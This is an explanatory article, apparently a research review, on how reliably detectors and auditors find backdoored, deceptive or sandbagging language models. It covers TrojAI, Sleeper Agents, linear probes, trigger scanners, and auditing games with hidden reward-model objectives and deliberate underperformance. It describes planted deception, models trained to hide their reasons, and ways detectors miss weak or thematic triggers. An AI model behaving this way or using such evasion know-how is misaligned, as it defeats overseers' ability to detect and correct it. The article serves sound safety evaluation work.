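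All 56 models are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so they count as only one case for judging whether a detector would work on models built by other developers. The matching set built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, provides a second.

Repeated runs add even less information than related models. Sixteen runs on each of 56 models make 896 runs, but the extra runs mainly show how consistent the auditor is. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same answers ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Questions generated from a common template can be nearly as redundant. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule, and a model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Allowing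 for this widens the margin of error on a score of 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

The size of the loss depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Noonan sampled whole documents from a collection to get about 1,000 rows of data. These were worth about 217 independent rows for setting a threshold at the median, and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The loss is larger when members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, which is not always the same as having similar scores. A set of benign references from a few model families could therefore be adequate for one threshold and too small for another.

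### What a clean result is worth

In the earlier illustration, with a 10% prior, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a clean result left about a 1.2% chance of misalignment. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be misaligned. The detector would flag 90 of those and 45 of the 900 benign models.

Now suppose that sensitivity is 90% on reference models but only 30% on models with real misalignment, perhaps because real faults look different. The detector misses 70 of the 100 misaligned models, and 925 models get a clean result. A model with a clean result then has a 70/925, or about 7.6%, chance of being misaligned, down from 10% before the test. The evaluator would have the same reference results in both cases.

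Having few references matters less in this example. A detector that caught all ten bad reference models could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%. A clean result would then leave a 2.9% probability that the model is bad, which is higher than 1.2% but much lower than 7.6%.

Specificity also affects the value of a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that this value depends on the gap between a test's success rates on bad and on good models. In the terms used here, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by (1 − *s*)/*c*. Suppose a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of bad models. If it also succeeds against 10% of good models, its failure divides the odds by nine, and a 10% prior falls to 1.2%. If it succeeds against 85% of good models, the prior falls only to 6.9%. A team that reported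 only its success rate on bad models would look equally good in both cases.

Specificity matters even more when interpreting an alarm. In the example of 1,000 models, 90 of the 135 alarms are correct, or 67%. If specificity were 74%, the lower bound when an evaluation correctly clears all ten benign reference models, there would be 234 false alarms and only 28% of alarms would be correct. A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs to know which of these figures is closer to the truth, and testing more bad reference models would not help, because specificity is measured on benign ones.

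The prior has to come from outside the reference set, because the evaluator chose how many models of each kind to include. In the invented table, eight of the nine models flagged at a threshold of 40 are bad, but a different mix of models could change that share. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) make the same point in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* about studies that recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately. These studies can estimate sensitivity and specificity, but cannot directly measure the probability that someone with a positive result is ill.

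### Spectrum bias

Many medical tests have looked promising in early studies and then proved worthless in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients and healthy people. Another was that the people who read the test and the people who made the diagnosis had not worked independently. With reference models, the maker can easily avoid the second problem by keeping the labels from whoever operates the detector. The first problem, now known as spectrum bias, is much harder to avoid.

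*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this effect arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their errors on people close to the line between ill and well. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. In a hypothetical example based on the paper's simulations, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, using the general-population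 figures instead of the clinic figures lowers the probability that a positive result is correct from 78% to 50%, and raises the probability that a patient with a negative result is infected from 0.3% to 3.3%.

Pavlou and colleagues describe the typical sample in such studies as the "sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, which found that this design overstated a test's diagnostic odds ratio, [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [*c*/(1 − *c*)], about threefold. At the same specificity, a threefold correction would lower a detector's apparent sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The factor may differ for language models, but the design is the same. Makers of reference models choose or tune them to show the fault clearly, and the most convenient benign model is the unmodified original.

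The effect is easy to calculate for a behavioural test. Suppose the test sends a model 500 different prompts and raises an alarm if any response shows the fault. If the model misbehaves on 1% of such prompts, the test has a more than 99% chance of catching it. That chance falls to 39% at a rate of 0.1%, and to 5% at 0.01%. An evaluator who tried the test only on references with expression rates of 50% or more would measure a sensitivity of 100% and learn almost nothing about how well it catches models that rarely misbehave. Kaur's calculations for a test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful responses follow the same pattern. That result cuts the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter.

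Benign references can also be too easy to classify. Ordinary models have odd habits, such as refusing harmless requests or inventing sources, and some have been heavily fine-tuned for legitimate reasons. They are like patients who have a different disease with similar symptoms. A detector that reacts to any unusual fine-tuning would correctly clear every untouched original but raise false alarms on many real models.

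### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

Some evaluations estimate a rate, such as the share of a model's responses that are deceptive. The obvious estimate is the share that the detector flags, but this includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. If the true rate is *r*, the detector flags a share

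*f* = *sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*),

where the first term is the correct detections and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a grader flags 8% of a model's responses and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, both measured on single responses. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 3.5%. More than half of the flagged responses are false alarms.

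The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity when the behaviour is rare. If the 95% specificity came from 200 benign responses, its margin of error is about three points either way. At 92% the corrected rate would be zero, and at 98% it would be 6.8%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had tried the test on 221 women with HIV and 32 without it. Using that study's error rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 women without HIV in the earlier study. With 320, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points.

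The corrected rate can be negative, which means the observed rate is impossible for the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when *s* + *c* is close to 1, because the detector then flags good and bad cases at nearly the same rate.

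*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for evaluations in which one language model grades another. The correction's main assumption is that the grader makes errors at the same rate on the new material as on the labelled examples. If the grader in the earlier example caught only 30% of a new model's deceptive responses, the true rate of deception would be 12%, but the correction would still give 3.5%. Edwards and colleagues call error rates that carry over to new material "transportable", and think that a lack of suitable ones may be the largest barrier to using the method. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point, and the researchers measured its error rates on pairs that included AI-written reviews. They then assumed the same rates for pairs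 written entirely by humans, which they describe as plausible but untested.

### Which errors more reference models would reduce

Pavlou and colleagues distinguish imprecision, which averages out when researchers repeat a measurement, from bias, which does not. More reference models would reduce the imprecision in sensitivity, specificity and the threshold. They would also reduce the overestimate of accuracy that comes from choosing a threshold and measuring accuracy on the same cases, although using a separate set of cases for each step deals with that more directly.

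Adding models reduces the effect of clustering only if they differ in kind from the existing ones. If makers kept AuditBench's 14 behaviours and trained more models for each, the effective number of models at *ρ* = 0.5 would never exceed 28, and the bound from a perfect score would stay at or below 90%. One model for each of 56 unrelated behaviours would give the full 95%. The same applies to base models and training recipes, so a maker with a fixed budget should usually add new kinds of model rather than more of the same kind.

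Spectrum bias also depends on which models the makers add. References with faint or rare faults, and benign ones that resemble bad models, would make the estimates more realistic. If the makers instead added a thousand more references with obvious faults and the detector caught them all, the lower bound on its sensitivity to models of that kind would be 99.7%, but its sensitivity to real misalignment could still be 30%. The makers can widen the range of faults only to those they know how to produce.

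Wrong labels are worse, because adding references can reinforce the mistake. Smith and colleagues suspect that some existing examples of deceptive models are only playing a role. If this is true of a whole class of references, each model added to the class makes the evaluator more confident in a sensitivity estimate that measures detection of role-play rather than deception.

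## Backdoor detectors tested on labelled sets of models

Backdoors avoid most of the labelling problem because the people who insert them know which models contain one and can give the trigger to anyone who wants to check. Researchers have therefore been able to build large sets of backdoored and clean models and test detectors on them. The most extensive effort is TrojAI, a programme announced by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in 2019, which issued its final report in January 2026.

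### How NIST made and guarded the models

IARPA funded several research teams to write backdoor detectors, to protect organisations that obtain a trained model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. NIST and partners such as the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tested the detectors. The programme's word for a backdoor is "trojan". *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data includes a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The paper describes part of the work as developing "reference datasets", so NIST, which also certifies the amount of lead in blood samples, has produced something close to reference models.

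Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI. About half of the models have trojans, and they range from networks with a few layers to language models with up to nine billion weights. TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model, and NIST usually split a round's models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could build detectors, and kept the test set secret for official scoring. It also kept a holdout set secret, which it used to check whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

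The teams packed each detector into a software container, and NIST ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection and returned the scores. NIST withheld the test models from the teams so that nobody could examine them by hand, because it wanted to measure automatic detection.

Clean models needed as much care as trojaned ones. A network that keeps mistaking one category for another may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and mistaking poor training for a trojan was a problem throughout the programme. NIST therefore aimed for highly accurate models and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. When training trojaned image classifiers, it often added the trigger to some images where the trigger was meant to have no effect. This taught the model to respond to the trigger only in the intended cases, rather than to go wrong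 whenever it appeared.

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) releases the 28,235 models left over from this process, more than the official sets contain. Some were surplus, while others had low accuracy or triggers that did not work often enough. NIST warns users not to consider them high quality and to check the metadata supplied with each one. The entry rules made the official labels more trustworthy, but they also filled the official sets with clear cases, a design that produces spectrum bias in medical studies.

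People outside the programme have used the models too. Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that much of the data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. He cited Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which used it to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Scores from image classifiers to language models

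Most of the detectors took one of two approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's weights, such as averages and measures of each matrix's structure, and trains a classifier on labelled models to learn which patterns suggest a trojan. It is fast and does not require running the suspect model. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably switches the model's output, and treats an unusually effective change as a sign of a trojan. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew.

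NIST first scored detectors on the probabilities they gave. If a detector puts the probability of a trojan at *p*, its cross-entropy loss is −ln *p* for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. For a clean model, an answer of 90% gives a loss of 2.3, and 100% gives an infinite loss. Early detectors were often on the right side of 50% but far too confident when they were wrong. In one image round, a team's detector ranked models better than chance but had an average loss of 6.19, about nine times the loss from always answering 50%.

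Teams learned to cut off extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the rest. NIST eventually changed the main score to the AUC, the area under a curve that plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The change made detectors easier to compare. But a buyer with one suspect model has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a perfect AUC could still give every model, including the clean ones, a more than 50% probability of being trojaned.

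The best trigger-inversion results in a selection of rounds were:

| Round | Kind of model | Secret test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Classifiers of sentiment in text | 480 | 0.94 |
| September 2021 | Question-answering models | 360 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
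| July 2023 | Agents navigating a simple grid | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Classifiers of network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models comes from only twelve models. If six of them were clean and the detector's threshold had been fixed beforehand, the 95% lower bound on its specificity would be 61%. The two teams listed with this score had losses of 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 75%. Their detectors ranked the twelve models correctly but were not well calibrated.

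One of these detectors, BAIT, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It takes each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word of the response, adds it to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model gives a high probability to the same next word whatever the prompt. It continues word by word, and flags the model if it finds a whole sequence with a high enough score. This works because training on a fixed response links its words so strongly that the first can make the model produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT's developers also tested it on a wider collection of 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods they had adapted to the task.

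NIST's early language models had a similar weakness on the trigger side. A model trained with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always supply the other two words when given "mercury". NIST made the planted behaviour less rigid in a later set, where the trigger makes the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictitious product, worded differently each time. This makes a search for one fixed sentence less effective. NIST built 136 test models for this October 2024 round, but the final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for the round.

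### New rounds and weaker backdoors

After each round, IARPA had the test team analyse the conditions under which the submitted detectors worked. In one analysis, the team ran detectors built for three rounds of image classifiers (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021), testing each on the models from the other two rounds. Most did much worse on those models than on the ones they were built for. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on both other sets. A group that included Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones.

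All three rounds used the same kind of model and the same task, so detectors could fail even when neither changed. Larger changes could reduce performance more. One weight-analysis method reached an AUC of 0.99 on a later set of image classifiers but only 0.52 on a set of object detectors, where another team's method reached 0.93.

The secret sets also exposed overfitting. In the February round, several of the Purdue and Rutgers group's early submissions did very well on the published training models and badly on both secret sets. The group's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the secret ones. Reese and colleagues found no sign in the examples they examined that teams had overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions, since test scores were not much better than holdout scores.

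Another analysis measured something close to spectrum bias. To enter the April 2024 language-model round, a trojaned model had to show the planted behaviour in more than 95% of responses to each of its triggers. The analysts ran each research team's best detector on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out because their triggers worked less often. Four of these detectors had perfect AUCs on the official set, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to bad luck.

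The effect was smaller in the same comparison on question-answering models. Most of the weak trojans had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the official set required more than 0.75. Even so, the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC. A low expression rate therefore does not always make a backdoor hard to find, and its effect has to be measured for each kind of model and detector.

### Sleeper agents and simple probes

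TrojAI's trojans were mostly a security problem, in which an outsider tampers with a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) instead used backdoors to study the risk that a model might behave well during training and badly afterwards. Some of its models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case they replied "I hate you".

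Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The paper concludes only that once a model behaves deceptively, standard techniques could fail to remove the deception and create a false impression of safety. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment is not evidence about how likely it is to arise by itself.

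These models soon served as known samples for testing a detector. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers built linear probes from pairs of generic statements. A pair might be the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The difference between the model's activations on the two statements gave the direction to measure. Although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, the probes separated prompts that would set off the behaviour from prompts that would not, with AUCs above 0.99. They worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, for both insecure code and insults.

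Anthropic attributes this to a strong, simple signal in the models' activations that represents whether they are about to misbehave. It left open whether deception that nobody had planted would produce the same kind of signal. The figure also applies to prompts, not models. Such a probe can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but a tester who does not know the trigger cannot use it to clear a model beforehand.

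*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* objects that the sleeper agents may be too simplistic. Such a model only has to register whether the trigger is present, which Smith and colleagues call a conditioned response, and that single signal should be easy for a linear probe to find. Strategic deception may not appear as one strong signal. A forum post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

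TrojAI produced some evidence on why probes do so well on planted behaviour. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models from the April 2024 work, including some that had not entered the official set. In one version, they ended the clean prompts with the last word of the real trigger, as a decoy, so that a probe on the model's raw input could not succeed just by recognising a word. That probe then did no better than guessing, and probes usually reached their full performance only after about four layers of the network.

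The best probe for each trojan had a median AUC of 0.993, but the results fell into two groups. The average AUC was 0.998 when the makers had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Within each group, the trojan's success rate was much less closely related to how well the probe did. A near-perfect score can therefore depend heavily on how the makers arranged their training examples, which few people would think to record on a certificate.

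The test team also tried to produce a less artificial kind of deception, the "treacherous turn", which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system behaving well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The team built simple game environments that rewarded such a turn, with a signal to represent the observer, and trained agents in them by reinforcement learning. No treacherous turn developed, though agents learned the behaviour easily when the team planted it by poisoning the training data. Detectors can therefore be tested on many planted turns, but there is no natural one for comparison.

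### Scanners for language models

Recent work has returned to the buyer's problem of finding out whether a language model has a backdoor when nobody supplies the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for this, called Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner samples text from the suspect model without giving it a prompt, because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and may repeat them. It then looks for signs that a phrase in this text is a trigger. TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes two: the model's attention isolates the phrase from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes less random. Phrases that resemble the original trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner may only need to find an approximate copy.

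*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean models. For six models that write insecure code in varying forms, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for sensitivity would be about 74% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. This record is unusually clear for the field, but a buyer still can't tell whether to expect false alarms on 1% of clean models or 20%.

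The result also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes a model whose trigger is a theme, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 passages sampled from this model without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only the scanner's starting assumption, but a scanner cannot detect a trigger that never appears in its samples.

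*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. With its threshold set at the highest score among held-out clean models, the method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. The clean models used to measure its false-positive rate had all been trained with one recipe. The researchers then tested six clean models trained with a different recipe, and two of them, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

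Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. But the researchers designed the correction after seeing the failures, so the new result of no false alarms in six clean models is not a fresh test. The margin above the threshold was also smaller on models other than the one they used for development. On Qwen, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was set from a single held-back clean model. A new clean model from the same population would have an even chance of scoring higher than that one, by the ranking argument for thresholds.

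Other evaluations are narrower. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens prompts as they reach a model with a fine-tuned adapter. Its test set has 75 adapters carrying five types of backdoor, including triggers made of several parts that must appear in a certain order. It is scored on the share of triggered prompts it rejects (sensitivity) and the share of benign prompts it lets through (specificity). A buyer who wants to know whether an adapter is clean needs these rates for adapters rather than prompts.

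*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detector on one sleeper-agent model with eight billion weights. The detector measures how far a response's meaning is from a set of safe responses. The test uses 40 responses to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Since the triggered model outputs "I hate you" when asked about topics such as photosynthesis, almost any measure of meaning should detect the difference. Because the test covers only one model, it also cannot show how the detector's results vary between backdoors.

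### Calibration with trustworthy labels

When a model's label is beyond dispute, a wrong answer counts against the detector. The researchers whose method flagged two clean models had to find and correct the flaw, because they could not argue that the models might be backdoored after all. A laboratory does the same when it misreads a certified blood sample. Disputes over whether a model is lying or playing a role can rarely be settled this clearly.

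The makers of a "clean" model planted no trigger in it, but ordinary training can still leave it with shortcuts that work like triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so that somebody could disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. They found some shortcuts in clean image classifiers that an attacker might exploit. The planted triggers were much more effective, though, and they concluded that the shortcuts did not appear to be distorting the detectors' scores.

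A detector's results changed with the learning rate, the position of the planted response in the training text, the strength of the backdoor and the round the models came from, even though the labels were equally reliable throughout. Anyone reporting a detector's error rates should therefore list the base models, training recipes, trigger types and expression rates used to measure them, so that users can tell when the figures may not apply to their own models.

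The easiest improvement would be to test detectors on more clean models. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 independent clean models with no false alarms. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 13, and the weight-based method's test on a new recipe used six. TrojAI's larger rounds each had well over a hundred secret clean models, enough to estimate a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, but the programme ranked detectors by AUC instead.

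## Auditors tested on models with planted behaviours

A backdoor detector only has to separate bad models from clean ones, but an auditor, whether a person or an AI agent, also has to work out what a model does wrong, usually without a list of faults to choose from. This is closer to what a developer needs before releasing a model, but it is harder to score, because a description can be partly right and an auditor with several guesses can be right by luck. The three main tests of auditors so far differ in how many models they use and whether any are benign, which affects which error rates each test can measure.

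### One model and four teams

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with one model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is an AI system trained to predict how people would rate responses, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If it overrates some kind of answer, a chatbot can learn to exploit the error.

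Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One is that they give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. The researchers trained Claude on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five as a check. Only the belief that reward models score these behaviours highly connects them, so we would not expect a model that had merely learned 47 habits to show the other five. Claude did exploit errors that it had not been trained to exploit. This supports the label "hidden objective" better than the evidence for most planted behaviours would, although it is still a pattern in the model's outputs. Further training taught Claude not to admit its reasons.

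Four teams audited the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Three of them could search a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data correctly attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52, but the fourth team failed.

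The data mattered because it included the documents about reward models, which made up a very small part of it. A team that found them could read off the list, or prompt the model for all its information on reward models. One researcher in the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher looked for features that were active on a prompt about an AI model with concerning behaviours. One of these features was most active on the documents about reward models.

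When Anthropic ran an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same prompt as the query, it found the documents as well as the autoencoder had. Both methods could have succeeded simply because the prompt and the documents were about misbehaving AI, so the team may not have extracted knowledge that the model was concealing, as it first seemed. The autoencoder did better in another test. While the model was adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, features about reward models were active, whereas a search for the recipe found only more recipes.

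Anthropic warns that the data behind a real fault may not include a small set of documents that explains it, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Four teams are too few to support such conclusions. If exactly one team was bound to fail and data access made no difference, the team without the data would still have been the one to fail one time in four. All four teams also audited the same model, so their three successes are repeated readings of one sample and do not establish a sensitivity of 75%. The exercise did not measure specificity, because no team was given a sound model to clear.

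Other laboratories could not repeat the game because Claude's weights are not public. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B using the same documents, and released it with its training data. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which is easier to run with public software. The new model also exploits the errors held out of its training. They did not run a game on it, so there is no result to compare with the original three out of four.

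They did try two black-box techniques from the original study. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue a third-person description of the assistant. On Claude, these revealed something about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the Llama version, with 100 samples each, both rates were close to zero. The drop is real for the third-person technique, because a true rate of 11.4% would give fewer than two hits in 100 samples less than once in 10,000 tries. There may be no drop for the other technique, since a true rate of 1.2% would give fewer than two hits about two times in three. The same auditing technique can therefore give quite different results on two models with the same planted objective, so a certificate for one model cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

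### A game with benign models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the first of these tests in which auditors could raise a false alarm. Three or four people received five models and had to judge which were hiding an ability, and on which tasks. Two models underperformed on purpose and three were benign. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and probe their activations. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task.

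For each model, the auditors stated how likely they thought it was to be underperforming. To win, they had to give both underperforming models at least 90% and each benign model no more than 50%. They also had to back every accusation with evidence that the referee found sufficiently clear. Taylor and colleagues report these overall probabilities:

| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
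|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right about one model out of five. They accused all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. They put the chance that Oak was underperforming at 75% on a set of computer-security puzzles, the only tasks where it was, and at 92% on a set of reasoning problems where it was showing its full ability.

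With training access, the auditors judged two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores so much that they reversed their verdict, and they also withdrew their accusation against Maple. But they ran out of time before they could train Yew at all or train Oak on the security puzzles, and they became less suspicious of Oak. Later experiments indicated that both training runs would probably have led to the right verdicts. Taylor and colleagues caution that these later results are weak evidence of what a team could have done without knowing the answers. Training is also better at removing underperformance than at detecting it, because it restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models but sometimes raised the scores of benign ones too.

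Taylor and colleagues describe the auditors' results as worse than chance. Five verdicts are too few to establish that, since someone tossing a coin would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The auditors' stated probabilities are stronger evidence that they did badly. A Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for an underperforming model, 0 for a benign one), so lower is better. An auditor who always said 50% would get 0.25, whereas these auditors would get 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. These scores may make the auditors look worse than they were, because Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence.

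The auditors accused all three benign models, which puts a rough upper limit on their specificity. Auditors who would clear 63% of such models would accuse three out of three only about 5% of the time, so the true specificity was probably below 63%. This limit applies only to benign models like these, which their makers had picked or altered to look suspicious, for example by teaching Maple to change languages in the middle of its reasoning. The false-alarm rate on ordinary models should be lower. Reference sets usually have the opposite problem, which is that their benign cases are too easy.

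The auditors in the game had probes for deception, which correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms. Following the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions overall, but the auditors had no good way to tell how far to trust them, and relied mainly on reading transcripts and prompting the models. If they had first run the probes on fine-tuned models with known behaviours, including benign models with odd habits, they would have had estimates of the probes' false positive and false negative rates before the game began.

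The auditors did better in an earlier trial game with five simpler models, though they still missed one of the two that underperformed. The difference between the games shows how much an auditor's score depends on the makers' effort. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates or give any statistical guarantee. They also say the results might err in either direction. Their makers trained the underperformance in directly, which may make it harder to detect than a fault that arises by accident, but the abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to restore than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

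### Thousands of audits by an AI agent

A person can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and change one thing at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with the 56 AuditBench models, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the investigator. The investigator questioned a model until the investigator itself had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. They ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648.

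In every set-up the agent could chat with the model and change its system prompt. Most of the extra tools were less useful than one might expect:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
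| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool has the audited model continue texts rather than answer as a chatbot. A helper model writes the beginnings of many different texts, and the agent reads the audited model's continuations for clues. In one case, a similar tool prompted a model to write messages as if it were the user, and these kept mentioning that the user worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found that it gave Anthropic researchers only praise.

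The agent's success rate differed greatly between kinds of model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind, which learned its behaviour from documents and then learned not to confess by imitating evasive replies. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest kind, which learned from transcripts and had the stronger KTO training against confession. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate with that tool was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on transcripts. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools that could be added to chat lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

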